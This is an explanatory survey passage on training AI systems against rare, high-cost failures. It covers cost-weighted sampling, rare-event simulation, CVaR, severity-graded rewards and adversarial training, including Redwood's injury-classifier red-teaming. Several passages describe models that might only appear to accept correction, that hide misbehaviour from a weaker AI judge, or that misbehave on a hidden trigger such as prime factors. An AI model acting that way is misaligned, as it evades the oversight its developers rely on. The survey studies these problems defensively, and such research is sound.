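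The trained model also recovered better from misleading reasoning that it hadn't seen before. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But it also gained less from correct reasoning, with the first 30% of a correct answer raising its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original. On the dose problem, such a model might abandon a correct calculation more often, so designers would need to check its pass rate from the original question as well as from the misleading openings.

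The method needs at least one failure to start from, and Kim and colleagues generated 960,000 answers to find failures. They could not use another 2,455 problems, because the model succeeded in all 128 attempts at each. A problem with a 99.99% pass rate would usually be excluded too, because 128 attempts have only a 1.3% chance of including a failure. Designers would have to search for such failures deliberately, for example by sampling low-reward answers more often than the model normally produces them, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) does.

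## Sampling examples by cost as well as error

Sampling by error alone rarely draws a dangerous example once the model mostly gets it right, while sampling by cost alone wastes draws on dangerous examples that the model already handles well. Sampling in proportion to cost times error gives the least noisy estimate of the cost-weighted gradient. This rule can only choose among examples that the program already has, so researchers in reinforcement learning have made rare events more frequent in simulators and trained separate models to retain information about past disasters. Some language model developers now grade training rewards by severity, but over a much narrower range than the thousandfold difference in the medication example.

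### The minimum-variance rule

Suppose the aim is to minimise the cost-weighted loss. The program draws example i with probability P(i) and multiplies its gradient by $c_i/(N\,P(i))$, which combines the cost weight with the correction weight. P(i) cancels from the expected update as before, so the sampling probabilities affect only the noise. Because the average is fixed, the variance is lowest when the mean squared step is lowest:

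$$\sum_i P(i)\left(\frac{c_i\lVert\nabla L_i\rVert}{N\,P(i)}\right)^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\frac{c_i^2\lVert\nabla L_i\rVert^2}{P(i)}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets a lower limit on the last sum:

$$\sum_i\frac{c_i^2\lVert\nabla L_i\rVert^2}{P(i)}\;\ge\;\Big(\sum_i c_i\lVert\nabla L_i\rVert\Big)^2$$

The two sides are equal only when P(i) is proportional to $c_i\lVert\nabla L_i\rVert$, the example's cost times the length of its gradient. Every step then has the same length, because the examples with the longest weighted gradients are sampled most often and receive the smallest corrections.

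When all costs are equal, this rule reduces to the gradient-length rule that Katharopoulos and Fleuret use, which *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2014) derived earlier. With equal gradient lengths, it becomes sampling in proportion to cost, as in the cost-proportionate theorem. *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives the general principle for estimating the average of a single quantity f(x) when x has distribution p(x), which is to draw x in proportion to p(x)|f(x)|.

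With a squared error, a transition's gradient is its TD error δ multiplied by the gradient of the network's value estimate. If the value gradient has about the same length for every transition, prioritised replay that samples in proportion to |δ|, with full importance-sampling correction, closely follows the minimum-variance rule for equal costs. Weighting each transition by its cost c changes the priority to c|δ|.

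Suppose the delivery robot's buffer holds ten transitions, each with a cost weight for the harm a wrong value estimate could cause. One transition is a step beside the staircase, with a cost weight of 1,000 and a TD error of 0.01. Another is an unpredictable wait for a lift, with a cost weight of 1 and an error of 5. The other eight each have a cost weight of 1 and an error of 0.1. All four schemes in the table apply both kinds of weight, so they have the same expected update.

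| Sampling | Staircase | Lift | Other eight together | Mean squared step, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 80% | 5 |
| By error | 0.2% | 86% | 14% | 233 |
| By cost | 99% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 102 |
| By cost times error | 63% | 32% | 5% | 1 |

Sampling by error alone or by cost alone is much noisier here than uniform sampling. The staircase accounts for 63% of the total priority under the combined rule, but sampling by error alone picks it about once in 580 draws. When it is picked, the step is about 370 times as long as under the combined rule.

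### Floors, caps and outdated estimates

The rule depends on current gradient lengths, but a replay buffer usually holds old ones. Under the combined rule, the staircase transition has a multiplier of 158. If the network has partly forgotten the danger and the error has risen from 0.01 to 1, the next draw will produce a step 100 times as long as intended. The program would never again draw a transition with a stored error of zero.

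A common safeguard is to draw a small share u of the examples uniformly. This adds little noise, since it multiplies the mean squared step by at most 1/(1 − u), an 11% increase when u is 0.1. But it does little to ensure that the program replays a rare, dangerous transition in a large buffer. If the program replays a million transitions an average of eight times each, drawing 10% uniformly guarantees each transition an average of only 0.8 draws, which leaves up to a 45% chance that it is never drawn. Drawing that 10% in proportion to cost instead would give a transition with a weight of 1,000 about 800 draws, if the others have a weight of 1.

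Designers may also cap the costs so that a few examples don't dominate. If they cap the staircase's cost at 100 for sampling only, the program draws the staircase 15% of the time and the mean squared step is 2.9 times the minimum, but the objective stays the same. If they cap the cost in the multiplier too, the objective changes, and an error beside the staircase counts a tenth as much as they intended.

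Cost estimates also go out of date. Once someone installs a gate at the top of the stairs, the weight of 1,000 is too high. The program can handle this by storing costs separately from priorities and computing each multiplier from the current cost and the probability it used for the draw. An old priority then adds noise but doesn't distort the objective.

The combined rule makes training on a cost-weighted objective more efficient, but dangerous examples remain scarce and the effect of cost weights can still fade. Katharopoulos and Fleuret measured their gains with equal costs, so the much larger differences in the table are only calculated and still need testing on real networks.

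### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator can supply the rare cases that a buffer lacks. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, consider events such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. In each state, the event occurs with a small known probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the agent does. The designers can raise this probability to $\hat\varepsilon$ but can't change anything else in the simulator. The learning algorithm then multiplies its targets by $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ after a rare event and by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$ after an ordinary step.

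The algorithm learns how far to raise the probability. It keeps running estimates of T, the part of a state's value that comes from rare events, and U, the part that comes from ordinary steps, and sets

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}$$

T is the event's true probability times the average value that follows it, so the algorithm again samples in proportion to probability times size. It starts $\hat\varepsilon$ at one half and keeps it from getting too close to 0 or 1. If ε is 0.001, the first correction weights are 0.002 and about 2, the same as for half-and-half sampling of the overdose data.

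Frank and colleagues first tested this on small random environments in which a one-in-a-thousand event brought a reward about 10,000 times the usual one. They gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300 steps for each step of their own method, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event. Their method still estimated values more accurately, and it did almost as well as an algorithm that could change every transition probability in the simulator.

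Their larger test simulated a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and undelivered traffic incurred heavy penalties. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days per link. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the ordinary estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure. The algorithm only evaluated a fixed plan, which connected the cities without any spare routes, and did not search for a better one.

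*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the approach to an agent that is still learning how to act. Its algorithm alternates between two updates. The first improves the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, using simulated episodes with correction weights. The second adjusts the simulator's settings to reduce the variance of the first. The designers therefore don't need to know in advance which events matter, though the simulator must be able to produce them.

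Ciosek and Whiteson tested this on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, they shifted the landscape and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. These episodes contribute roughly ten times as much expected penalty as the rest, so sampling by probability times penalty size would make them about 91% of the training data. The algorithm learned to generate the shifted episodes about 80% of the time when the car could tell which landscape it was in, and about 90% of the time when it couldn't.

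When the car could tell the landscapes apart, an otherwise identical learner that trained on rare episodes at their natural frequency barely reduced the overall penalty. It improved on ordinary episodes, which made up most of its data but hardly affected the total. The new algorithm learned the ordinary episodes more slowly, which was worthwhile given the penalties. When the car couldn't tell the landscapes apart, the new algorithm soon caught up on the ordinary episodes too, because what it learned in the rare ones carried over. In a further test, it taught a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was only occasionally within reach, a task the other learner failed to solve.

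Both methods need the event's true probability to calculate the correction weights. If the designers underestimate the probability of link failures tenfold, the corrections will make failures count for a tenth of what they should, however many the simulator produces. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later proposed choosing the simulator's settings by the expected improvement from the next policy update, instead of by variance.

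### Remembering disasters with a danger model

An agent that learns to avoid the actions that cause a disaster no longer has examples of that disaster in its recent experience. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that deep Q-networks then forget the danger and repeat the mistake. A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because it stops having an effect once the last disastrous transitions have left the replay buffer. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, since disasters become an ever smaller share of the data.

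They demonstrated this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and falls off if it goes too far. The network quickly learned to turn back near the edge. With further training it started moving right wherever it was, and kept falling occasionally. On Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the network settled into a constant rate of failures.

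Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates F(s), the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states just before it in a permanent danger buffer, and it keeps earlier states and those from uneventful play in a safe buffer. The fear network trains on equal numbers from each. The main network then learns from the target

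$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike corrected sampling, this changes the objective, because the agent now pays for entering states from which a disaster is likely, even if none happens.

On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 20 steps because, with a radius of 5, the fear model in the unsuccessful runs detected danger too late to keep the pole from falling. In three Atari games, agents with the fear model scored higher than ordinary ones. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids but about as many in Seaquest, where they may have accepted more deaths in return for points.

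Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often during training, but this did no better than the ordinary network. They concluded that the agent needs a warning before the disaster. The result suggests that replaying only the catastrophic states isn't enough, but the paper gives few details of the comparison, so it doesn't rule out prioritised replay that also covers the steps leading up to a disaster.

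The penalty can also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With their Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the reduction is at most 0.005. With the λ = 40 they used for Adventure Seeker and the same ε, the limit is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee. The method also has to observe a catastrophe before it can learn to avoid it.

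### Objectives that need no cost for each example

Designers who can't put a number on each error can instead train for the worst results. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It has a convenient form for training:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α of examples from the rest. Examples with a higher loss get a weight of 1/α and those with a lower loss get zero, so training on the worst 5% gives each of those examples a weight of 20. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead divides the examples into groups and minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss. It needs a group label for each example but no costs.

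Neither method accounts for stakes unless the loss already reflects them. The table compares two versions of the medication assistant, assuming every question of a given kind has the same loss.

| | Share of questions | Cost weight | Loss, version A | Loss, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 94.9% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Discontinued brand names | 5% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Overdoses | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
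| **Expected cost** | | | **0.094** | **0.284** |
| **CVaR, worst 5%** | | | **0.50** | **0.30** |
| **Worst group's loss** | | | **0.50** | **0.30** |

Version A's expected cost is a third of version B's, but version B scores better on both CVaR and the worst-group measure because it does better on obscure brand names. Choosing a smaller fraction than 5% wouldn't help, since brand names have the highest loss in both versions. Multiplying each loss by its cost first would make version A score better on both measures, but it would require the costs that the designers were trying to do without. A designer who knows which kinds of question are dangerous, but not how dangerous they are, could apply the worst-group objective to those kinds only.

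Like other loss-driven methods, CVaR tends to concentrate on mislabelled examples. Worst-group training is less affected by scattered labelling errors because it averages the loss over each group. However, like cost weights, it can lose its effect once a network fits every training example.

A model's average performance can hide worsening performance on one group. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained two language models on conflicting human preferences with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The models increasingly favoured the majority's preferred answers, while their margins on the minority's preferences were negative and kept falling.

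*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns from a reward model trained on people's judgements. The paper reports fewer harmful outputs than the standard method produced. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested the approach in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, using a very small model with 70 million parameters. The table compares training on the worst 10% of answers with training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. Higher scores are better.

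| Task | Scored on | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Harmlessness | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Training on the worst answers improved the tail in all three tasks. In the film-review task it appears to have lowered broader performance, although the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The harmlessness score doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, so we can't tell from these results how much the extra caution reduced helpfulness.

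Liu and colleagues' own method trains a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution later. At levels it hadn't trained on, it performed almost as well as models trained separately for each level. It scored 8.54 for harmlessness in the worst 20% of answers, compared with 8.58 for the separately trained models.

Both methods take the worst answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. They protect against an occasional terrible answer to a common question, but still weight a rare question only by its frequency, as in ordinary training.

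### Grading language-model rewards by severity

The largest published test of severity grading comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company changed the safety training of GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The new training scores the answer itself, with the reward

$$r=h\cdot s$$

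where h is helpfulness from 0 to 1, and s is 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor one. A refusal that offers a useful alternative can also score well on helpfulness.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with the old method and one with the new. Human reviewers compared their answers to requests related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the old model's, and the new model gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

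The remaining failures were also generally milder. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 14.7% could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3 model, but the two models differ in many other ways. Even the controlled experiment can't isolate the effect of grading by severity, because the new method also rewarded constructive refusals and taught the model a wider range of responses. On malicious requests, the new model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the old one, though Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly less severe.

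Multiplying helpfulness by safety also limits how much a severe violation can lower the reward. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a 1% chance of a severe violation, while a cautious answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and no risk. Their expected rewards are 0.99 and 0.90, so training favours the detailed answer. If a severe violation had a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the detailed answer's expected reward would be about −9.

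Medical projects have used explicit penalties, but these also span a narrow range. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) subtracts 3 points for advice that could harm the particular patient, 2 for missing a safety warning sign and 1.5 for underestimating how severe a case is. It counts only the worst failure in each of two groups and limits the total reward to a fixed range. *RadHiera* (2025) gives more weight to critical conditions, such as a collapsed lung, when scoring the conclusions of radiology reports. *Doctor-R1* (2025) gives a large negative reward for any violation of safety, reasoning or accuracy. This replaces the usual weighted score, so a model can't make up for a dangerous answer with empathy and clarity.

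Larger penalties can make training unstable. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained therapy chatbots with the same penalty for four kinds of safety violation, and tested several penalty sizes. The violation rate was 43% with no penalty and 13% with a penalty of 0.1, and the chatbots' therapy skills improved in both cases. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early in training and disrupted learning. These penalties didn't vary with severity, but the result suggests that simply setting a penalty to 1,000 would make training difficult.

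A reward model can also be taught which violations are worse than others. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, used a language model to rank types of violation by severity and to write stricter and more lenient versions of the same safety rule. They kept a pair of rules only if a statistical test confirmed which was stricter, then trained the reward model to score the same conversation differently under the two rules, by a set margin. They report that language models trained with these rewards balanced helpfulness and safety better than existing methods did. However, the margin teaches only the order of severity, so the reward model doesn't learn when one violation is a thousand times worse than another.

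A model trained on a reward that reflects the stakes may still miss rare cases. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter medical language model on simulated patients. The model could ask about symptoms and test results, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, before choosing an action. The reward for each action depended on how ill the patient really was. Training on this reward alone often raised the average score but made the model stop asking questions too soon and miss rare emergencies.

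Murphy and Saenz then gave extra credit during training for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the diagnostic task, this improved the overall score across three training runs and avoided the collapse on high-risk cases that ordinary training had sometimes produced. A version that trained questioning and decision-making separately did even better on high-risk patients at its best point, but asked too many questions of patients who weren't seriously ill. Only 2 of the 60 test patients in that task were high-risk, so the evidence on them is thin.

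They also started from a model whose supervised training had included too few high-risk examples, and tested it on 200 patients, 14 of them high-risk. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make up for this shortage, even though the model sometimes produced the right behaviour. A simulator could generate more high-risk patients, as in Frank and colleagues' method. The correction weights would be left out if emergencies should also count for more.

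## Finding high-impact failures that the training data lack

Cost weights have no effect on situations that the data don't contain. Suppose one kind of overdose question makes up a millionth of what patients ask. A data set of 100,000 questions then has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the weight given to such questions doesn't change what the medication assistant learns. Sampling rules have the same limit. Developers therefore search for inputs on which the model fails and add them to the training data, a method called adversarial training. In a 2022 test, this doubled the time people needed to find a new failure but didn't measurably lower the failure rate on ordinary inputs.

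### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Some systems don't need such a search, because they can learn from their mistakes in use. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2021 that continued training is enough as long as no single decision matters much. The developers keep collecting the decisions that the system faces, judge them and retrain the system on them. If patients start asking new kinds of question, the system does badly for a while and then adapts. Nobody has to anticipate the change, because the mistakes in the meantime do little harm in total.

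Christiano expresses the aim as a limit on the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss should grow no faster than

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Proofs of such limits usually require a bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks don't have, but Christiano expects networks to behave similarly.

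Suppose the medication assistant has answered a million questions and retraining lags ten questions behind. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is about 0.01 per question if the loss from any one error is at most 1, and 10 per question if that loss can reach 1,000. The guarantee is useless in the second case, because sending every patient to emergency help would keep the loss to at most 1 per question.

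The argument fails because it assumes that developers can tolerate the errors that happen before retraining corrects them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how developers might argue that a system trained through debate is safe to use. It depends on the same assumption and covers only settings in which it takes many bad actions to cause unacceptable harm. When the stakes are high, developers can no longer rely on continued training to keep the error rate steady.

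Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make a similar criticism of learning theory. The usual standard requires an algorithm's average loss per step to approach zero, which allows a thousand disasters in a million steps as long as the share keeps falling. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If each of 10,000 answers has a 99.99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 37%.

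Their agent can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks on an ever smaller share of steps can be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn, their algorithm asks less and less often while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The proof assumes that what the mentor did in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For the medication assistant, two drugs with nearly identical names but different safe doses would have to count as very dissimilar.

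### Learning with catastrophes

An agent doesn't always have time to ask a mentor. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) had already described a way to supervise the agent in advance. An oracle, such as a team of reviewers, reads a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and decides whether its behaviour was catastrophic. The transcript can come from an imagined episode, so training can begin before the agent meets a real case. The agent can't consult the oracle once it is in use.

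Christiano judges the agent by its probability of causing a catastrophe and by its total reward if it causes none. The goal is to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. Under a cost matrix, by comparison, enough routine successes can make up for a disaster.

If the developers could consult the oracle without limit, they could prevent catastrophes with a simple loop:

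1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

With a competent learner, the loop ends after a limited number of additions. But the search in step 1 has too many possible inputs to check them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ strings of 20 words, and a patient might type any that make sense.

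Christiano therefore suggests replacing the full search with an adversary, a second agent that earns a reward whenever it provokes a catastrophe. Each success goes into the first agent's training data, and that agent starts real work only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. This is the general form of adversarial training. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) later argued that standard evaluations detect rare catastrophic failures so inefficiently that they can create a false sense of safety. A run of failed attacks can also mislead, because an adversary that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

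In response to Christiano's post, Rohin Shah at first doubted that developers need to train against catastrophes explicitly, since even a modestly capable agent that accepts correction should know to avoid them. Wei Dai replied that, without such training, developers might end up with an agent that only appears to accept correction on the training inputs. Shah accepted this point.

Shah also objected to the assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the world does. If the oracle judges only outcomes, no such policy exists, because some disasters will happen regardless of the agent's actions. Christiano's definition partly deals with this by requiring both a catastrophically bad decision and observations that the agent should be able to handle. But the oracle must then decide what the agent could have foreseen. If a patient lies about how many tablets they took, the oracle shouldn't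 blame the assistant for believing them, though it might blame it for not asking. Shah thought the post should have stated this requirement, and added that such training prevents only foreseeable catastrophes.

Another commenter, avturchin, proposed training a separate model to predict the oracle's verdict, for use when there is no time to ask the oracle. This model would resemble the fear network of Lipton and colleagues, but it could learn from imagined disasters before a real one happened.

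### Guessing where the dangers are

*Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, gives a condition under which a targeted search works. Let q be the distribution of the inputs on which a given policy causes a catastrophe, and $\hat q$ the developers' guess at that distribution. The guess contains a "grain of truth" if, for some known constant a and every input x,

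$$\hat q(x)\;\ge\;\frac{q(x)}{a}$$

If the policy always fails on its dangerous inputs, each draw from $\hat q$ then has at least a $1/a$ chance of exposing a failure, however rare those inputs are in real use. With $a = 100$, 300 draws have a 95% chance of finding a failure. Finding a one-in-a-million failure with the same confidence by sampling ordinary questions would take about 3 million draws. Correction weights can convert the results back to real-world frequencies, as in Frank and colleagues' simulator.

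The condition is hard to meet because it has to hold for every policy the learner might choose. If the developers' guess leaves out a whole type of danger, such as overdoses from skin patches, no value of *a* is large enough. The method also needs a training phase in which catastrophes do no real harm.

### The injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a project that Christiano had proposed. A language model read three sentences of a story and suggested a fourth, and a classifier rejected any suggestion that it scored as likely to introduce a physical injury. Any injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophic failure, a harmless stand-in for a real one. People can usually recognise an injury in a story, but nobody can write an exact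 rule for one, which makes the task a reasonable model of harder safety problems.

The classifier had 304 million parameters and trained on 166,210 labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues then searched for injuries that it missed, in three rounds. Contractors wrote examples by hand, a language model paraphrased them, and contractors wrote more with the help of a software tool. After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the new examples replacing an equal number of ordinary ones, so any improvement came from better data rather than more. By the end, about 11% of the training set came from the search.

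They set the threshold as low as they could without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories. For the final classifier, this was about 0.18%. The cost-matrix formula gives this threshold when missing an injury is about 550 times as bad as rejecting a harmless sentence. The table compares the classifiers before and after adversarial training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in randomly sampled text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
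| Harmless text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The miss rate was already low before the adversarial training, so it was mostly due to the strict threshold. Story quality stayed high because the language model could generate another sentence when the classifier rejected one, but a patient with an urgent question may have no such harmless alternative. The random sample had only two misses to begin with and could hardly have shown an improvement, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long it took to find failures.

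The time the contractors needed to find a failure doubled but was still under an hour. Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the remaining failures seem to be mainly old ones that training had not removed rather than new ones.

### What the project's authors concluded later

Ziegler described the results as "a little bit disappointing" in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). A month later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), he wrote that the team's first announcement had been too positive. A colleague had since spent about 40 minutes constructing an example with an explicit, fatal injury, and the classifier put the chance that it was injurious at 0.10%. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to more readily flag text in the style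 of the contractors' examples, without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere.

The classifier hadn't properly learned the new examples either. With the threshold at 50%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples as harmless, although most were injurious. Ziegler attributed this to the models being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team didn't report testing whether giving these examples more weight would help. It might have in models that small, though perhaps with worse performance on ordinary examples.

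The contractors' instructions were also a problem. They were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so they mostly produced borderline cases, such as an indirect hint that someone had been hurt the day before. Like sampling by error alone, the search rewarded mistakes regardless of severity. Ziegler thought the team would have had a better chance of removing the worst failures if it had rewarded contractors for finding them. For the medication assistant, finding a missed fatal dose should earn a tester far more than finding a dozen ambiguous remarks about headaches.

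Ziegler also regretted retraining the classifier only once while the contractors were using the final tool. Many of them found a simple trick and kept repeating it. More frequent retraining would have made each trick stop working sooner and pushed them to explore other kinds of failure. Because of these shortcomings, he didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work.

### Recent work on language models

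Adversarial training has since become common among AI developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plan for robust training, which gives much of the contractors' work to AI. One model generates difficult inputs, and a cheaper AI judge helps select the important ones and scores the answers. The judge takes the role of Christiano's oracle and passes doubtful cases to slower, more careful oversight. This allows a far larger search, but the judge is less accurate than careful oversight and often weaker than the model it supervises. If bad behaviour disappears during training, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways that the judge can't detect. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend checking the finished model with techniques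 that weren't used in training.

They also suggest prioritising updates on data where the model's behaviour is especially likely to matter, and cite Cobb and colleagues' utility term and Schaul and colleagues' prioritised replay as ways to do this. There is little evidence that either method works for this purpose, because the first was tried only on mild differences in severity and the second selects examples by how surprising they are rather than by how much is at stake.

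*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) also addresses which failures to train on. Its method groups confirmed failures into recurring kinds, such as errors with negation or with numbers, and learns which kinds to sample for retraining within a fixed budget. This should avoid using up the budget on hundreds of versions of one trick, as happened with the injury classifier. But the method prioritises the failures that are most useful for making the model robust, which may not be the most harmful ones. A version for the medication assistant would also have to account for how much harm each kind of failure does.

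A model can see a phrase often in training without learning the behaviour that should go with it. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) found that a few short phrases predict when a language model's attempt at a problem will fail. Late in the training of a model with a billion parameters, these phrases appeared in about 7% of its attempts at school mathematics problems. Those attempts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. Many of the phrases were self-corrections, such as "Let's recheck". They were common in the model's earlier training data, where a typical phrase matched about 57,000 documents, but the model had not learned to recheck an answer productively. A developer who only counted how often a topic or phrase appears in the data would miss this kind of gap.

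*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) aims to teach a model to recover after it has begun an unsafe answer. Earlier training of this kind used a fixed set of harmful openings. This method uses openings that the current model produces under attack, so the examples stay current as the model changes, unlike those in the injury project. As with Kim and colleagues' method, the developers must first provoke the failure.

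### How much harm an adversary could cause

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked for a theory that connects an adversary's power to the severity of the failures it can cause. *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, gives examples of failures ranging from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a recommendation of 100 times the right dose. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

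For one simple kind of adversary, the CVaR formula gives an answer. Suppose someone can make any question up to K times as likely as it normally is. The highest expected cost they can cause per question is the average cost over the worst 1/K of ordinary cases. If the assistant makes a mistake costing 1,000 on one question in a million, and no other mistakes, the figures are:

| Adversary's power, K | Highest expected cost per question |
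|---|---|
| 1 (no adversary) | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If an adversary can reproduce the exact question, its rarity gives no protection. Ordinary users can unintentionally have a similar effect, for instance if a popular video leads thousands of people to ask about the same dangerous dose. The formula doesn't solve AISI's problem, though, because it requires knowing the harm from the assistant's answers to questions that nobody has tried. AISI also asks how much extra data it would take, without retraining from scratch, to rule out a harmful input discovered after deployment.

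### Failures that the search misses

Adversarial training generally needs examples of a failure to fix it, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted, and it can make a model less robust to attacks it wasn't trained on. Shah and colleagues doubt that repeated rounds of this training eventually produce a robust model, since each round may only fix the failures that were easiest to find. Experience so far supports this doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says attackers consistently develop new attacks that work on the most advanced models, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says testers regularly miss failures before deployment.

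One reply is that the searches for failures have been too weak. Ziegler argued that, with enough rounds of retraining, examples in a recognisably adversarial style would stop fooling the classifier. Contractors would then have to write examples that look like ordinary text, which the classifier could learn to reject only by recognising injuries. Using larger models may also help. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Howe and others, which found that adversarial training becomes a better defence as language models grow, although attacks on them remained easy to find.

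A stronger search still can't find an input that nobody can construct. Shah and colleagues describe a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a very large number. The model can easily check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers can't work them out. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposed an early form of a remedy, which is to relax the requirement for a real input. In the version that Shah and colleagues describe, the testers alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to imitate the state that the factors would produce. They then train the model to behave well in that state. This is difficult because the altered state must not represent the harmful action as what the developers want. If it did, training the model to avoid the action would teach it to act against their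 apparent wishes.

Developers can also reduce the harm from the remaining failures. AISI asks how to restrict what a system can do in the small share of cases where its training fails. The debate safety case suggests applying something like continued training to candidate actions before the system carries them out. The medication assistant could, for example, send any draft answer that mentions a dose to a pharmacist before the patient sees it. If the pharmacist catches a dangerous draft, the only harm is a delay, and the developers can add the draft to the training data. Christiano's low-stakes argument applies again to the drafts that the pharmacist catches, but not to those the pharmacist misses.

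## Checking whether high-impact failures have become rarer

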